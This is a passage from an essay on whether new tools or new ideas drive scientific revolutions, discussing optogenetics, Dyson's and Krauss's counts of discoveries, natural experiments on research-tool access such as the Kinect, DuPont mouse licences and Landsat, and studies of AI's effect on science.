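Bickle has since gone further, arguing in *Putting Theory in its Place* that theory in laboratory sciences is "secondary to and entirely dependent upon" new tools, and that the tools come from tinkering without theory. One of his examples is the patch clamp, a glass pipette pressed against a neuron to measure the current through a single channel, about a millionth of a millionth of an ampere. Erwin Neher and Bert Sakmann spent four years trying to use theory to improve the seal between glass and membrane, without success, before a lucky observation solved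 the problem. This is good evidence that theory did not produce the seal, but weaker evidence that the tool was developed without theory, since Neher and Sakmann wanted to measure channels that physiologists had already proposed.

Bickle's way of choosing cases is also a problem. He looked for "game changers" that made a lot of new work possible, and each of the four he listed is the arrival of a technique. A list chosen this way was almost certain to show that techniques matter.

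### Parker's reply

Parker kept to Kuhn's stricter definition, in which a revolution replaces one paradigm with an incompatible one. He agreed that optogenetics had revolutionised experiments, but found no concept that it had changed. Kuhn would have called two of its results normal science. In one, a group controlled thirst in mice by targeting a brain structure that researchers had linked to drinking since at least 1970. The new finding was that two kinds of neuron within the structure have opposite effects, though press releases announced the discovery of the brain's drinking circuit. Parker called the other result, the false-memory experiment, impressive, but it supplied a missing kind of evidence for an existing hypothesis.

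Several people who use optogenetics had reached the same conclusion in 2015. Sheena Josselyn called its results "confirmatory". Edward Boyden, who was first author on the 2005 paper from Deisseroth's laboratory that introduced the method, wrote that "no major paradigm shift" had come from it. Parker also proposed a practical check. He thought someone who stopped working on long-term potentiation before 1990 could easily read the field's papers after two decades of gene targeting, because the terms and many of the open questions are the same.

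He then looked at conceptual changes in the history of neuroscience and asked how much tools had contributed. Until the end of the eighteenth century, most physicians believed that nerves carried "animal spirits", which moved muscles by inflating them. Evidence against this had accumulated for a long time (a contracting muscle doesn't grow in volume, for instance), but physicians abandoned the belief only after Luigi Galvani's experiments on frogs offered electricity as an alternative. The next question was how fast the electrical signal travels. Johannes Müller thought it was too fast to measure. Hermann von Helmholtz measured it with new equipment, yet he held that the assumption of infinite speed, not a lack of technique, had delayed the field.

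Helmholtz's remark deserves some weight because he built the experiment, but the equipment still mattered. The signal in a frog's nerve travels at roughly 30 metres per second, so it covers five centimetres in less than two thousandths of a second. Nobody could have timed that by eye, whatever they assumed. The remark does suggest that physiologists could have made the measurement sooner if they had thought it worth trying.

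Parker's other cases are mixed. The idea that different parts of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, have different functions owes most to Franz Joseph Gall, who inferred it from bumps on people's skulls. Gall was wrong about the details, but he used no new instrument, so his case is a clear counterexample to the claim that theory depends entirely on tools. The dispute over whether the nervous system is a continuous network or a set of separate cells is a less clear case. Camillo Golgi and Santiago Ramón y Cajal took opposite sides while using the same stain, which Golgi had invented. Parker concluded that the stain could not have triggered the change, but without it the two men might have had nothing to argue about.

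The case of John Eccles seems to me to count against Parker, if it counts for anyone.

Eccles believed that neurons in the spinal cord signal to one another electrically. Around 1951 he recorded from inside them with glass pipettes less than a thousandth of a millimetre wide, saw the opposite of what his theory predicted, and gave the theory up. Parker credits this change of mind to the philosopher Karl Popper, who had encouraged Eccles to state the theory precisely enough for a result to refute it. Popper's advice may explain why Eccles accepted the refutation, but he could not have obtained the result without the pipettes.

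Parker's list is also as selective as Bickle's. It includes only large changes in concepts, so it leaves out any tool that transformed a field's work without changing its concepts.

### How much of the dispute is about a word

Parker accepted that new tools can be revolutionary in the dictionary's sense of a dramatic or wide-reaching change. Bickle wrote that anyone who denied that gene targeting was a revolution would misunderstand its significance, which is a claim about its importance. Both could agree that optogenetics had transformed experiments but, by the time they wrote, had not replaced the main concepts of neuroscience.

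A Nobel Prize has since settled whether optogenetics was important. In October 2026 the Nobel Assembly honoured Deisseroth, Peter Hegemann and Georg Nagel for discoveries about "light-gated ion channels and optogenetics" (*The Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine 2026*). The press release credited them with founding "a new era in neuroscience", as quoted in Xinhua's *Why 2026 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine awards optogenetics* (2026). The 2007 release for Capecchi's prize had used nearly the same words about genetics, and neither phrase implies that anyone had to abandon a theory.

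Still, optogenetics changed which questions researchers could answer. As Xinhua explained, they could previously see which parts of the brain became active as an animal formed a memory, but not whether that activity caused anything. Now they can activate the neurons and watch what happens. (These results also need careful interpretation, because experiments Bickle cites suggest that suddenly switching neurons on or off can disturb other circuits downstream.) Using optogenetics to test an old explanation fits neither of Dyson's two kinds of revolution.

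The remaining substantive disagreement is about what causes concepts to change. Gall's case rules out Bickle's strongest claim, but Eccles's use of pipettes suggests that Parker underestimated the role of tools.

### Why a field takes up a tool

Bickle's *From Microscopes to Optogenetics* also uses optogenetics to defend Ian Hacking's view that experiment is relatively independent of theory. In *Why have "revolutionary" tools found purchase in memory science?*, Colaço and Robins (2023) objected that this may hold for building a tool but not for adopting it. They also pointed out that the problem Bickle says motivated gene targeting includes a hypothesis about memory.

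Deisseroth is a practising psychiatrist who wanted to find the causes of illnesses such as depression. The developers of optogenetics did not list memory among its likely uses, but memory researchers performed the experiments that made it famous. Memory researchers also adopted what Colaço and Robins call "clarifiers", chemical treatments that make a whole brain transparent so that researchers can trace neurons through it under a microscope without slicing it. The developers of these treatments mainly wanted to study diseased tissue.

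Colaço and Robins trace this to how most of those researchers think about memory. On the usual view, an experience leaves a physical trace in particular neurons, called an engram, which the brain stores and later reactivates. Optogenetics is obviously useful to anyone who believes this, because switching on chosen neurons with light can activate the trace without ordinary recall. Experimenters have found engrams that survive when an animal can no longer retrieve the memory, which is probably the best example of optogenetics revealing something new to explain. Researchers who think of memory mainly as a way of imagining or predicting events do not use the tool to look for individual memories. Those who think memories are stored in molecules inside cells would have little reason to want transparent brains, and some of them have proposed looking for genes associated with performance on memory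 tests.

Colaço and Robins admit that part of their argument rests on imagining how the field would have developed with different beliefs, and that someone who believes in molecular memory could have reasons to use optogenetics. The method has also spread through research on sleep, addiction, pain and anxiety, so a theory of memory can't explain its success in general. But their distinction is useful for dating a revolution, because a tool can be available for years before researchers have a reason to use it. The philosopher Carl Craver, in *To Better Twist the Lion's Tail*, compares the process to artificial selection, with researchers keeping the tools that serve their aims.

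### Three tests

The dispute suggests three separate tests, concerning timing, substitution and content.

The timing test is to find which ingredient arrived last. If the change followed soon after, that ingredient was probably what the field lacked. Biochemists described a light-driven protein from a salt-loving microbe in 1971. Francis Crick suggested in 1979 that light might be the way to control one type of neuron without affecting others (Pama, Colzato and Hommel, 2013, *Optogenetics as a neuromodulation tool in cognitive neuroscience*). The first signs of light-gated channels in a green alga came in 1991, according to *Two Decades of Optogenetic Tools* (2025). Nagel, Hegemann and their colleagues described the two channelrhodopsins in 2002 and 2003. Deisseroth's group had one of them working in rat neurons by 2005, 26 years after Crick's suggestion but only about two years after the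 protein was described.

The protein therefore seems to have been what was missing, but only for switching neurons on. Halorhodopsin, which can silence a neuron by pumping chloride into it, was the subject of Hegemann's doctoral thesis in 1984 (Torres-Fernández, 2026, *Premio Nobel de Fisiología o Medicina 2026*), but neuroscientists began using it to silence neurons only in the 2000s. *A bibliometric profile of optogenetics* (2023) notes that researchers had known some of the method's essential elements for up to fifty years without thinking of using them to control cells. For silencing, what was missing may have been the idea of using the protein, or a good way to get its gene into neurons.

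The second test is whether something else would have served, since the last thing to arrive may also be easy to replace. Two laboratories had already made cells respond to light by other means, but Hegemann and Nagel (2013), in *From channelrhodopsins to optogenetics*, judged those systems either too complicated or too slow. A later method uses an engineered receptor that responds only to a particular drug. It needs no implanted light and would have served for many questions about which neurons affect behaviour, but the drug acts far too slowly to control individual signals. The channel was therefore hard to replace where timing mattered. But Hegemann and Nagel list five laboratories that published successful uses of the channel in 2005 and 2006, which suggests that optogenetics would have arrived at about the same time without any one of them.

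Historians can only estimate what would have happened without a given tool. Machine learning researchers can often get better evidence by retraining a system with one component removed.

The content test is whether the field's concepts and questions changed, and a good way to apply it is to consider Parker's researcher who left before 1990. The answer can change with time. Boyden and Josselyn gave their verdicts ten years after the first experiments, and Copernicus's book had few followers fifty years after it appeared.

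Timing and substitution are evidence about what caused a change, while content describes what kind of change it was. Bickle's case for optogenetics is mostly about cause and Parker's reply is mostly about content, so both can be largely right. The Copernican revolution differs from optogenetics in both cause and content, because the idea arrived last and changed what astronomers thought the Earth was.

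### Ideas that work as tools

All three tests assume that one can tell a tool from an idea, and this was difficult long before anyone wrote software. The historian of chemistry Ursula Klein used the term "paper tools" for written symbols that scientists manipulate to get results. Her main example was the chemical formula, which Jöns Jacob Berzelius introduced in the 1810s. In the 1830s Jean-Baptiste Dumas used formulas to work out what happens when chlorine acts on alcohol and produces a liquid called chloral. In modern notation the reaction is

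C₂H₆O + 4 Cl₂ → C₂HCl₃O + 5 HCl.

The atoms on each side must balance, and comparing the first formula with the third shows that the alcohol has lost five hydrogen atoms and gained three chlorine atoms. Dumas concluded that chlorine can take the place of hydrogen in a compound. Berzelius, who had invented the notation, rejected this because his own theory gave the two elements opposite electrical characters. Klein argued that working with the formulas had helped to produce the new concept.

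Gigerenzer (1991), in *From Tools to Theories*, proposed that new ideas can come from scientists' tools, as when psychologists turned their tools for analysing data into theories of how the mind works. Analysis of variance, for example, is a statistical method for working out which of several factors accounts for differences in a set of measurements. In 1967 Harold Kelley proposed that ordinary people unconsciously do much the same calculation when they decide what caused an event.

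Signal detection theory shows how much such a borrowing can change. It treats a person listening for a faint tone as a statistician choosing between two hypotheses. Suppose one listener reports a tone on 84 per cent of the trials that have one and on 50 per cent of those that don't, while another reports it on 50 and 16 per cent. Judged by the tones they caught, the first has better hearing. The theory instead measures sensitivity as

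z(correct reports) − z(false alarms),

where z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. For the first listener this is about 1 − 0 = 1, and for the second about 0 − (−1) = 1. Their hearing is equally good, and the first is simply readier to say yes. That passes the content test easily, since psychologists could now ask about a listener's willingness to report a tone separately from the ability to hear it. The tool had come first, but its effect was to supply a concept, and it did so without revealing any new phenomenon.

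The digital computer, another of Gigerenzer's examples, became a model of thought in a similar way. Gigerenzer and Sturm warn that this process can favour theories that resemble the research tools, even though the data are supposed to test theories neutrally.

### Sorting machine learning's ingredients

Processors and datasets are clearly tools, since a processor does the same arithmetic whatever theory its user holds, and a dataset resembles a collection of specimens. Software libraries, which are collections of reusable code, are tools too. The main ones for machine learning carry out backpropagation automatically, so a researcher can train a new kind of network without doing any calculus. Somebody had to invent that method, but people who use the libraries don't have to work it out again.

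Benchmarks resemble measuring instruments, but each also reflects a judgement about what is worth measuring. A benchmark that scores systems on naming the objects in photographs encourages researchers to work on that task, much as the detectors Galison studied affected what physicists would accept as a discovery.

Learning rules and architectures are ideas that also work as tools. People can get results from backpropagation, as they can from a chemical formula, without asking where it came from. The transformer is hard to classify as an idea or a tool for the same reason, and also because it made good use of processors that laboratories already had.

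One workable rule is to classify an ingredient by its role in a particular episode. An architecture, for example, is an idea in the work that introduces it and a tool in later work that uses it unchanged. But under this rule, a history of the people who adopt methods will include more tool-driven advances than a history of the people who invent them. It is safer to put these mixed ingredients in a separate group and check whether a conclusion holds both when they all count as tools and when they all count as ideas.

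A trained model starts as a product of research and can become an instrument for more of it. Channelrhodopsin made the same change. Hegemann wanted to know how a single-celled alga swims towards light, and the protein was part of the answer before anyone put it into a neuron. He and Nagel later wrote, in a passage that Torres-Fernández quotes, that they had not expected their work to interest readers of a medical journal. In machine learning the change can happen much faster, since a laboratory can use a model to label data or write code on the day training finishes. If the model then proposes a better learning rule, a tool has produced an idea, and the timing test needs separate dates for the model and the rule.

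## Counts of major discoveries

Dyson gave numbers for his claim that tools start scientific revolutions more often than ideas do. In the talk that Rickard reposted, he counted six major idea-driven revolutions in five hundred years, those of Copernicus, Newton, Darwin, Maxwell, Einstein and Freud, and added quantum mechanics as a seventh. Over the same period he counted "about twenty" tool-driven ones, roughly three quarters of the total. He named the telescope and X-ray diffraction but declined to list the rest.

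He gave no rule for sorting revolutions into the two groups. He thought the tool-driven ones were less impressive to the public but equally important to science, and he didn't explain how he judged importance. He never named eighteen of the twenty tool-driven revolutions, so nobody can check them. Even the seven idea-driven ones are open to argument, since Freud is a surprising inclusion and Lavoisier's chemistry and Mendel's genetics are missing. The ratio also depends on how disputed cases are classified. If seven of the twenty were like the steam engine, where one historian credits the engine and another credits Carnot, moving them to the other group would leave fourteen idea-driven revolutions and thirteen tool-driven ones.

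### Krauss's 761 discoveries

Alexander Krauss, of the London School of Economics and the Spanish National Research Council, has made much larger counts. In his book *The Engine of Scientific Discovery* (2026), he argues that new methods and tools spark major breakthroughs. A review in *Nature* recommended the book as a guide for AI-driven science.

In *Redefining the scientific method*, Krauss (2024) started with all 533 discoveries that won a Nobel Prize in science between 1901 and 2022. He added 228 more from seven general books that list the hundred greatest scientists or discoveries, such as *100 Scientists Who Shaped World History*. For each of the 761, he mainly examined the publication that reported the discovery. He coded the discovery as using observation if the publication described collecting data by eye, as using experimentation if it reported an experiment, and as testing a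 hypothesis if it proposed and assessed an explanation. He also recorded whether the discovery used a "sophisticated" method or instrument, meaning one that extends people's senses or powers of reasoning.

This procedure is far better than Dyson's because other people can repeat it. But 633 of the discoveries date from the Nobel era and only 128 from before it, when Copernicus, Newton, Darwin and Maxwell worked. The list therefore covers most of Dyson's five centuries thinly.

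Krauss found that a quarter of the discoveries since 1900 did not combine observation, experiment and hypothesis testing, the method textbooks prescribe. About 23 per cent involved no experiment, 17 per cent tested no hypothesis and 6 per cent used no observation, with some overlap. This is good evidence that the textbook method isn't universal. It doesn't favour tools over ideas, because the exceptions include both researchers who explored without a hypothesis and theorists who ran no experiments, such as Roger Penrose, who published a mathematical proof about black holes in 1965.

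Krauss also found that every Nobel-winning discovery used a sophisticated method or instrument, and concluded that such tools are necessary for modern discovery. This finding depends largely on what he counts as a method. He includes mathematics and statistics, so Penrose's proof counts as a discovery made with a method, and so does the Nash equilibrium, a central concept of game theory. Krauss (2024), in *How nobel-prize breakthroughs in economics emerge and the field's influential empirical methods*, similarly treats new game theory of 1950 as a method that opened the field of information economics. Ursula Klein's work on chemical formulas shows that symbols on paper can serve as tools. But if all mathematics is a tool, then even theorists who work only on paper are using tools, and hardly any discovery in physics could count as idea-driven.

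The other difficulty, which a narrower definition would not remove, is that almost all research uses some method. Statistical methods contributed to 62 per cent of the major discoveries, but they also appear in a great many papers that report no major discovery. The 62 per cent is informative only when compared with the share of ordinary research that uses statistical methods.

### Abandoned discoveries and lucky ones

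Krauss used nearly the same list to argue against Kuhn. In *Debunking revolutionary paradigm shifts* (2024), he reported that scientists had later abandoned only about 1 per cent of the discoveries, which would be seven or eight, and had not completely abandoned any major method or field. He concluded that science is mostly cumulative.

The result from this list could hardly have been very different, because people who write books about the hundred greatest discoveries choose ones that still stand. Chemists relied on phlogiston for much of the eighteenth century, but nobody would now put it in such a book. Nobel committees usually wait until other scientists have accepted a result, although they do make mistakes, as when Johannes Fibiger won a prize for the hypothesis that a worm causes stomach cancer.

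Kuhn's criterion for a revolution, moreover, was replacement by an incompatible paradigm, not abandonment. Engineers used Newton's mechanics to send people to the Moon, so it survives by Krauss's measure, but Kuhn thought Einstein had changed the meaning of "mass". Astronomy also continued after Copernicus. The survival of methods fits Galison's picture of physics rather well, but it doesn't show how often theories change.

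*Predictable serendipity* (2026), also by Krauss, comes closer to Dyson's claim. Scientists reported a lucky moment in about one in six of the major discoveries. Krauss traced these discoveries to the first use of a powerful new tool, which let researchers see things they were not looking for. For example, an improved microscope revealed cells, and a new spectrograph detected the first planet outside the Solar System. He argued that such discoveries come soon after the tool, and that other researchers with the same tool could have made them.

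This is the most direct support for Dyson in these studies, because a surprise is by definition something no theory had led the discoverer to expect. But some lucky finds needed no new instrument. Krauss credits the discovery of X-rays to the discharge tube, but Röntgen's equipment was already common. Alexander Fleming saw that a mould had killed the bacteria in a culture left exposed during a family holiday. *Scientific Creativity*, which recounts Fleming's case, also cites an earlier analysis in which about 25 per cent of discoveries relied on chance in some significant way. Even on that higher figure, the argument from surprise covers only a minority of discoveries.

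### Tools that led nowhere

In *Discovery tools*, Krauss (2026) found that 149 of the 533 Nobel-winning discoveries, or 28 per cent, were themselves methods or instruments. He also examined ten of the most productive tools, each of which contributed to at least four later prizes, and found that their inventors were generally trying to overcome a defect in an existing tool. Theodor Svedberg built the ultracentrifuge because the ultramicroscope was too limited for studying small particles. His student Arne Tiselius then developed electrophoresis, which separates molecules by their electric charge, because the ultracentrifuge was also limited. Most of the ten tools cost less than $1,000 to develop, in 2025 prices.

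Krauss takes this as a reason to set up laboratories devoted to inventing methods. But he compared the ten inventors only with other Nobel-winning discoverers, so everyone in the comparison had succeeded. Presumably, many scientists have been frustrated by an instrument, built a cheap replacement and discovered nothing with it. Krauss acknowledges that many new methods do not survive and that "we only see methods that make it into publications". Without data on the failures, we can't tell whether improving a tool often leads to a discovery or is merely something many scientists try.

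Some invented figures show how much this could matter. Suppose that over Dyson's five centuries scientists introduced 2,000 new tools and 100 new general theories. If twenty of the tools and seven of the theories started revolutions, the success rates would be

20 ÷ 2,000 = 1 per cent for tools, and 7 ÷ 100 = 7 per cent for theories.

Dyson would be right that most revolutions began with a tool, but any one theory would have been seven times as likely as any one tool to begin one. Someone deciding what to fund would want the success rates and the costs. Dyson's tally gives only the number of revolutions that began with tools and with theories, without the number of each that were tried.

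In *The rise of methods-driven science*, Krauss, Rosenfeld and Bornmann (2026) estimated how common new methods are in ordinary science. They trained a program to recognise papers that introduce a new procedure, algorithm or instrument from the wording of their titles and abstracts. They applied it to 3.1 million papers published between 1980 and 2019, sampled at five levels of citation. Methods papers made up 30 to 40 per cent of the papers at every level, from the most-cited 1 per cent to the least-cited 1 per cent.

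Krauss and colleagues conclude that methods are fundamental to research at every level, which counts against the view that new methods distinguish important work from the rest. Their result also gives a rough base rate to compare with the 28 per cent of Nobel-winning discoveries that were methods. The share of methods papers rose from about 20 per cent in 1980 to 40 per cent in 2019. Methods are therefore 1.4 times as common among the Nobel discoveries as in ordinary science by the earlier figure, but only 0.7 times as common by the later one. Many of the Nobel discoveries were made before 1980, which is a reason to prefer the earlier figure, but the two studies also define a method differently, so these figures can't establish whether methods are over-represented.

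### A list of revolutions instead of prizes

Prizes are a doubtful sign of a revolution. The microbiologists Arturo Casadevall and Ferric Fang pointed out that some great discoveries never win one and some winners are not revolutionary. In *Revolutionary Science* (2016), they instead defined a revolution as a conceptual or technological breakthrough that allows a dramatic advance in understanding, launches a new field and greatly influences others. They left out the Nobel-winning discovery of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, because it started no new discipline and had little effect outside virology and closely related fields.

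Their table lists 25 revolutions, from Copernicus to the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a way of copying a tiny sample of DNA millions of times. They classed five as conceptual, seventeen as experimental and three as both. "Experimental" is a broader label than "tool-driven", so the similarity between this seventeen-to-five split and Dyson's twenty to seven may be misleading. Only about seven of the seventeen are themselves tools or techniques: the light microscope, vaccination, computers, the transistor, DNA sequencing, molecular cloning and PCR. Most of the others are findings, such as radioactivity and the germ theory of disease, which may or may not have come from new tools. They also classed thermodynamics as experimental and dated it to 1824, although Carnot's publication that year was an argument about an idealized engine.

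The histories behind the labels are more useful than the totals. PCR is a tool, but Kary Mullis said the idea came to him on a night drive in California. Other researchers had published the basic concept more than a decade earlier, and the method also needed a heat-resistant enzyme from a microbe. Continental drift is listed as conceptual. Alfred Wegener proposed it in 1912 without a mechanism for how continents could move, and it succeeded only half a century later, when new technology let geologists show that the sea floor was spreading. If the cause of a revolution is whatever arrived last, this one was tool-driven. Casadevall and Fang classify the laser as both conceptual and experimental and date the work from 1917, whereas Krauss treats it as a tool that began with Charles Townes's microwave version in 1954.

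Casadevall and Fang concluded that revolutions have no common structure. The discoveries of viruses and prions (infectious proteins) came after anomalies had built up into a crisis, much as Kuhn described, while the structure of DNA was found through ordinary puzzle-solving, without a crisis. They admitted that their list was partly subjective and that 25 cases were too few for firm conclusions. These limits matter more for a ratio of tool-driven to idea-driven revolutions than for their own conclusion, because a few well-documented exceptions are enough to show that revolutions do not all begin the same way.

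Nobel citations, the short phrases in which the Nobel Committee states what a prize is for, have a related problem, because they name the achievement and not its cause. *Two Types of Natural Kind Discovery* (2025) sorts these citations by type. About 38 per cent concern instruments and 14 per cent general theory, but the largest group, at 46 per cent, consists of discoveries of natural kinds, such as a new type of particle. Physicists may find a particle because a theory predicted it or because a new detector happened to record it, and the citation need not mention either.

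### The comparison that is missing

A better count would separate the choice of revolutions from the question of what caused them. Bornmann, Haunschild and colleagues (2026), in *Revolutionary discoveries and the disruption index*, describe a planned survey that does part of this for immunology. They will ask experienced immunologists to name a revolutionary discovery and the papers that reported it, and then to rate it on features such as whether it resolved a crisis or introduced new methods. They will compare the nominated papers with a baseline from the rest of the field, using a measure called the disruption index:

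(F − B) ÷ (F + B + R).

F is the number of later papers that cite the nominated paper but none of its references. B is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and R is the number that cite only the references. A paper with F = 60, B = 20 and R = 20 scores 0.4, which suggests that it has partly displaced the work it built on. Earlier studies disagree about whether Nobel-winning papers score higher than typical ones.

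The survey will test the index, though, not Dyson's claim. Bornmann and colleagues also plan to exclude methods papers that matter at least as much in other fields, because these collect so many citations; one paper on measuring protein has more than 355,000. Excluding them is sensible in a study of immunology, but it removes the general-purpose tools that Dyson and Krauss consider most important.

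To test whether tools start revolutions, researchers could borrow a design from epidemiology and match each major discovery with several ordinary papers from the same field and year. Coders would then record whether each paper used a tool less than, say, five years old, and whether it introduced a new concept. Ideally, they would not know which papers had become famous or which theory the study was meant to test. Krauss did his counts as a proponent of what he calls, in *Science of science*, the "new-methods-drive-science theory". Blinding would be difficult for the most famous papers, since any biologist would recognise the double helix paper, but it should work for less famous discoveries.

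Suppose the coders found a new tool in 60 per cent of the major discoveries and 30 per cent of the ordinary papers. The odds of a new tool would be 60 to 40 in the first group and 30 to 70 in the second, so the odds ratio would be 1.5 ÷ 0.43, or about 3.5. If the figure for ordinary papers were also 60 per cent, the ratio would be 1, and new tools would be no more common in major discoveries than in ordinary papers. Counts of the years between AI breakthroughs and the algorithms and datasets they used need a similar comparison, with algorithms and datasets that never led to a breakthrough.

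A complete test would also follow new tools and theories forward from the year they appeared, including the ones that failed. Tools are easier to trace, through patents and manufacturers' catalogues, while many failed theories are never published. Even an odds ratio of 3.5 could have another explanation, because the best-funded laboratories often get new instruments first and might have made more discoveries than others even without them.

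## Natural experiments on access to research tools

The laboratories that usually get a new tool first also have other advantages, which makes the tool's own effect hard to measure. Assigning tools by lottery would separate the two, but this rarely happens. Occasionally, a company or government makes a tool cheap or removes a legal restriction on it, mostly for reasons unrelated to what scientists were about to discover. Economists call this a natural experiment because they can compare the researchers or topics affected by the change with similar ones that were not.

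In November 2010 Microsoft released the Kinect, a $150 accessory for its Xbox games console that tracked players' movements in three dimensions. An electronics company offered a prize for software that would connect the Kinect to other machines, and Microsoft responded that it would work with law enforcement to prevent tampering. Within a week a Spanish student who didn't own an Xbox had written the software. Before the Kinect, computer scientists who studied motion had to write elaborate programs to interpret flat images, or pay $10,000 to $20,000 for a 3D camera that still needed a lot of custom code.

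Furman and Teodoridis (2020), in *Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers’ Trajectories*, used a large library of engineering papers to compare the four years before the launch with the four years after. They matched people who had already published on motion sensing with people in other areas who had similar numbers of papers and co-authors and a similar range of topics. The motion-sensing researchers went from an average of 1.18 papers a year to 1.25, while the others fell from 1.21 to 1.15. The method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that without the Kinect both groups would have changed in the same way. The effect is then

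(1.25 ÷ 1.18) ÷ (1.15 ÷ 1.21) ≈ 1.11,

or about 11 per cent more papers than expected. Furman and Teodoridis's full model, which also adjusts for the length of each person's career, gives 9 per cent.

They measured variety with a program that sorted papers into about fifty topics based on which words tended to occur together. The motion-sensing researchers covered about 5 per cent more distinct topics each year than expected, and the most specialised among them broadened the most. One adapted computer-vision methods to diagnosing malaria.

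The effects look far larger for people who first published on motion sensing after the launch, with 65 per cent more papers and 43 per cent more topics. But Furman and Teodoridis selected this group by what its members did afterwards. Someone who writes ten papers after 2010 is more likely to write at least one about motion sensing than someone who writes two, so the group would look productive even if the Kinect had no effect. Leaving out the motion-sensing papers lowers the figures to 36 and 21 per cent but doesn't remove this problem. The smaller effects on established researchers are more trustworthy, though they may owe something to the Kinect's publicity and low price as well as to the work it automated.

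### New users and new topics

A change in patent licensing created a similar natural experiment in genetics. In the 1990s the chemical company DuPont controlled two techniques for engineering mice. Cre-lox lets researchers delete a gene in one chosen tissue, and the OncoMouse carries a gene that makes it prone to cancer. DuPont restricted academic use of both and claimed rights over later discoveries. In 1998 and 1999 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) negotiated agreements that gave academic scientists free licences. Knockout mice, the kind that Silva and Tonegawa used to study memory, make a good comparison because the University of Utah held a patent on the technique but didn't enforce it.

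In the working paper *Of Mice and Academics*, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2009) traced citations to the papers that introduced 2,171 kinds of mouse, 130 of them made with DuPont's techniques. They assumed that scientists who use a mouse cite the paper that introduced it. After the agreements, citations to the affected mice rose by 30 per cent relative to the others. Much of this increase came from newcomers. Citations by senior scientists who had not cited a given mouse before rose by 38 per cent, while citations by those who had rose by a statistically insignificant 13 per cent.

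The number of keywords never before linked to a given mouse rose by 26 per cent, while the number of familiar ones did not rise. Murray and colleagues took this as evidence of new lines of research. But citations grew by about the same proportion as new keywords, so most of the extra variety may have come from an increase in the number of papers, rather than from the typical paper becoming more unusual.

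The effect also depended on which barrier was removed. Cre-lox mice had been hard to get. When they became easier to get, citations to them in basic-research journals more than doubled, while citations in applied journals did not change. The exact figure is uncertain because the sample included only 28 kinds of Cre-lox mouse. Scientists could already get OncoMice from a non-profit laboratory, but DuPont's claims on later discoveries discouraged them from developing applications. Removing those claims raised citations in applied journals by 57 per cent and had no significant effect on basic research. In the published version of the paper, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016) found no fall in the creation of new engineered mice, despite the worry that people will stop inventing tools if they can't charge for them.

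The Cre-lox agreement was not entirely independent of the research it affected. Russo reports in *Technology Transfer Pact Could Be A Model for Future Agreements* that it followed months of complaints. Scientists may have complained most about the mice that were about to become most useful, and citations would then have risen even without the agreement. Murray and colleagues answered that the timing was a surprise and that citations had not started to rise beforehand, although they admitted their year-by-year estimates were imprecise.

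The comparison for satellite images is better in this respect, because it depends partly on clouds. From 1985 a private company sold images from the US government's Landsat satellites for $4,400 each and forbade buyers to share them. In 1995 the government took the programme back, cut the price to $2,500 and allowed free sharing. The cost of six images for a study fell from $26,400 to $15,000, or to nothing if a colleague already had them.

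Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan (2020), in *Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science*, divided the Earth's surface into squares about 115 miles across. By 1985 cloud and technical faults had left some squares with far fewer good images than others. The poorly covered squares served as the comparison group, because cheaper images should help less where there are few to buy. After 1995 the number of papers about well-covered squares tripled relative to the rest, and the number of highly cited papers rose sixfold from a very low base. The chance that a square had any paper in a given year rose by only about half. This suggests that much of the growth was in papers about places scientists were already studying.

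In the cheaper period, teams new to Landsat also introduced 3,982 locations that nobody had studied with it before, compared with 1,965 for teams that included an earlier user. Newcomers wrote more papers in total, but after adjusting for this they were still 15 per cent more likely to introduce a new place. They also used more words new to Landsat research, 2.49 per paper compared with 1.73. In one case, researchers used the images to study a freshwater snail that spreads disease in China's Sichuan province, a subject that Western users probably had little reason to consider.

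Nagaraj and colleagues called these findings about variety descriptive, because the findings aren't based on the comparison between cloudy and clear squares. Scientists in China and many other countries were publishing more in the 1990s anyway, and some would have published on local questions even at the old price. The tripling of papers is therefore much better evidence of cause and effect than the new places and words are.

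### AI as a research tool

In 1957 the economist Zvi Griliches called hybrid corn "the invention of a method of inventing", because breeders could use the same technique to develop varieties for many regions. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation* (Cockburn, Henderson and Stern, 2019) applied the phrase to deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. The paper distinguished tools that make existing research cheaper from tools that change which problems researchers can attempt. Engineered mice changed which problems researchers could attempt, but only in biomedicine. Deep learning might do so in almost any field that needs classification or prediction, and the paper compared it to the lens, which improved spectacles and also made the microscope and telescope possible.

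Their data on papers and patents from 1990 to 2015 showed that research on learning systems turned rapidly towards applications after 2009. This is evidence that the tool was spreading, but the comparison with lenses was a forecast. They also warned that open algorithms might not be enough to let newcomers in, because the methods need large datasets and their owners have reasons to keep them private.

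Hao, Xu and colleagues studied scientists' adoption of AI in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024; published in *Nature* in 2026). They trained a language model to find papers that used AI among 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences, published between 1980 and 2025. It identified 310,957, or 0.75 per cent. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used AI became project leaders 1.37 years earlier.

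To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues had another model convert each paper into a list of 768 numbers, so that papers on similar subjects lay close together. They then measured how wide a region each sample of papers covered. The region was 4.63 per cent narrower for AI papers than for others, and the gap appeared in more than 70 per cent of about two hundred subfields. They concluded that AI tools "appear to automate established fields rather than explore new ones". In Kuhn's terms, that would make AI mainly an aid to normal science.

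This study isn't a natural experiment, because no outside event determined who used AI. Ambitious scientists may adopt AI sooner and would probably have published more without it. Hao and colleagues found similar advantages when they compared people with similar early careers, which weakens this objection, but those people may still have differed in ambition or funding. The finding about topics compares AI papers with other papers, rather than science before and after AI. Fewer than one paper in a hundred used AI, so these papers can hardly have narrowed natural science as a whole. Papers that share any method may also be closer in topic than papers chosen at random, so a better comparison would be with papers that share another technique, such as X-ray diffraction.

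Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, reached a more favourable result from over a million papers. They counted a paper as creative if it was both novel and highly cited, and found that AI papers were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely to rank in the top tenth. Papers that applied an existing AI model tended to combine familiar knowledge in unusual ways. Papers that adapted a model to a particular problem were more likely to introduce new phrases, which they used as a sign of new concepts. These findings are also only associations, and they don't contradict Hao and colleagues' result, because many papers can each make an unusual combination and still study the same few subjects.

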